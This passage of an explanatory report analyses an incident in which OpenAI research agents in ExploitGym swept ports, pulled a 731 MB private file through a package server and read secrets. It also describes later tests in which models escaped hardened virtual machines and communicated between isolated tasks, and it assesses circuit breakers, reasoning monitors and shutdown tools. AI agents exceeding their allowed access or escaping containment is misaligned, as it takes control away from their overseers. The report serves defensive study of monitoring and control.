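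An automatic stop at 12:03 would probably have prevented both steps if it had been applied to the right accounts or agents. The alert identified the server's accounts, so a breaker could have suspended them immediately. That would also have cut off legitimate research jobs that needed packages, but this seems a minor disruption for a research system on a Sunday. The breaker could not yet have targeted specific agents, because responders connected the alert to ExploitGym only later.

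Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A breaker can block traffic from a model that people have forgotten is running, but only if that traffic passes through the breaker.

### OpenAI's changes

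Several of the changes in OpenAI's technical report resemble parts of a circuit breaker. The company is adding intrusion detection, detection of data leaving the network, and volumetric detection, which looks for unusual amounts of traffic, to approved network connections. OpenAI describes these as means of detection and gives no threshold at which they would cut a connection. Volumetric detection might have flagged the overload of 4 July. It is less certain to have flagged the 731 MB private file that agents brought in through the package server on 12 July, because package servers routinely handle large files.

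Risky model code now has to run behind two independent layers of network isolation, one around the agent's environment and one around the whole cluster of machines. Further controls are meant to keep a compromised service from changing its own network limits. These measures address the captured gateway problem better than any counter could.

OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

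On 19 July, these rules would have led to a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. They might have mattered even more on 27 June. The port sweep was real, so nobody could have dismissed it as a false alarm. If OpenAI had classed it as severe, staff would have been expected to pause the run.

The weak point is that a person still has to respond to the alert. OpenAI was therefore working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short time, which would be a circuit breaker with a delay for human judgement. It was also working on tools to halt all agent jobs or all evaluation jobs.

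OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company ran this test itself on an incident it had already studied, and the result gives little indication of how many false alarms the monitor raises in an ordinary week. The signal is still useful for a breaker because neither a browser nor a gateway can get it by counting requests.

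### Since August

OpenAI moved frontier model training and testing into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI then resumed frontier training with stronger defences. Its *Safety* page lists the 9 November announcement of Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads".

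OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the clearest step towards a breaker on 18 November. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. A single detected connection trips this breaker, so the agents' low rate of three attempts a minute would not have prevented it from tripping. Monitoring also covers all internal uses in which models have tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

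For research systems, OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. At the average pace of 11 July, agents would take about three actions in that time, and about 1,800 in the 5 hours and 34 minutes it took to begin the shutdown on 19 July. However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and most of those hours were spent working out what the alert meant.
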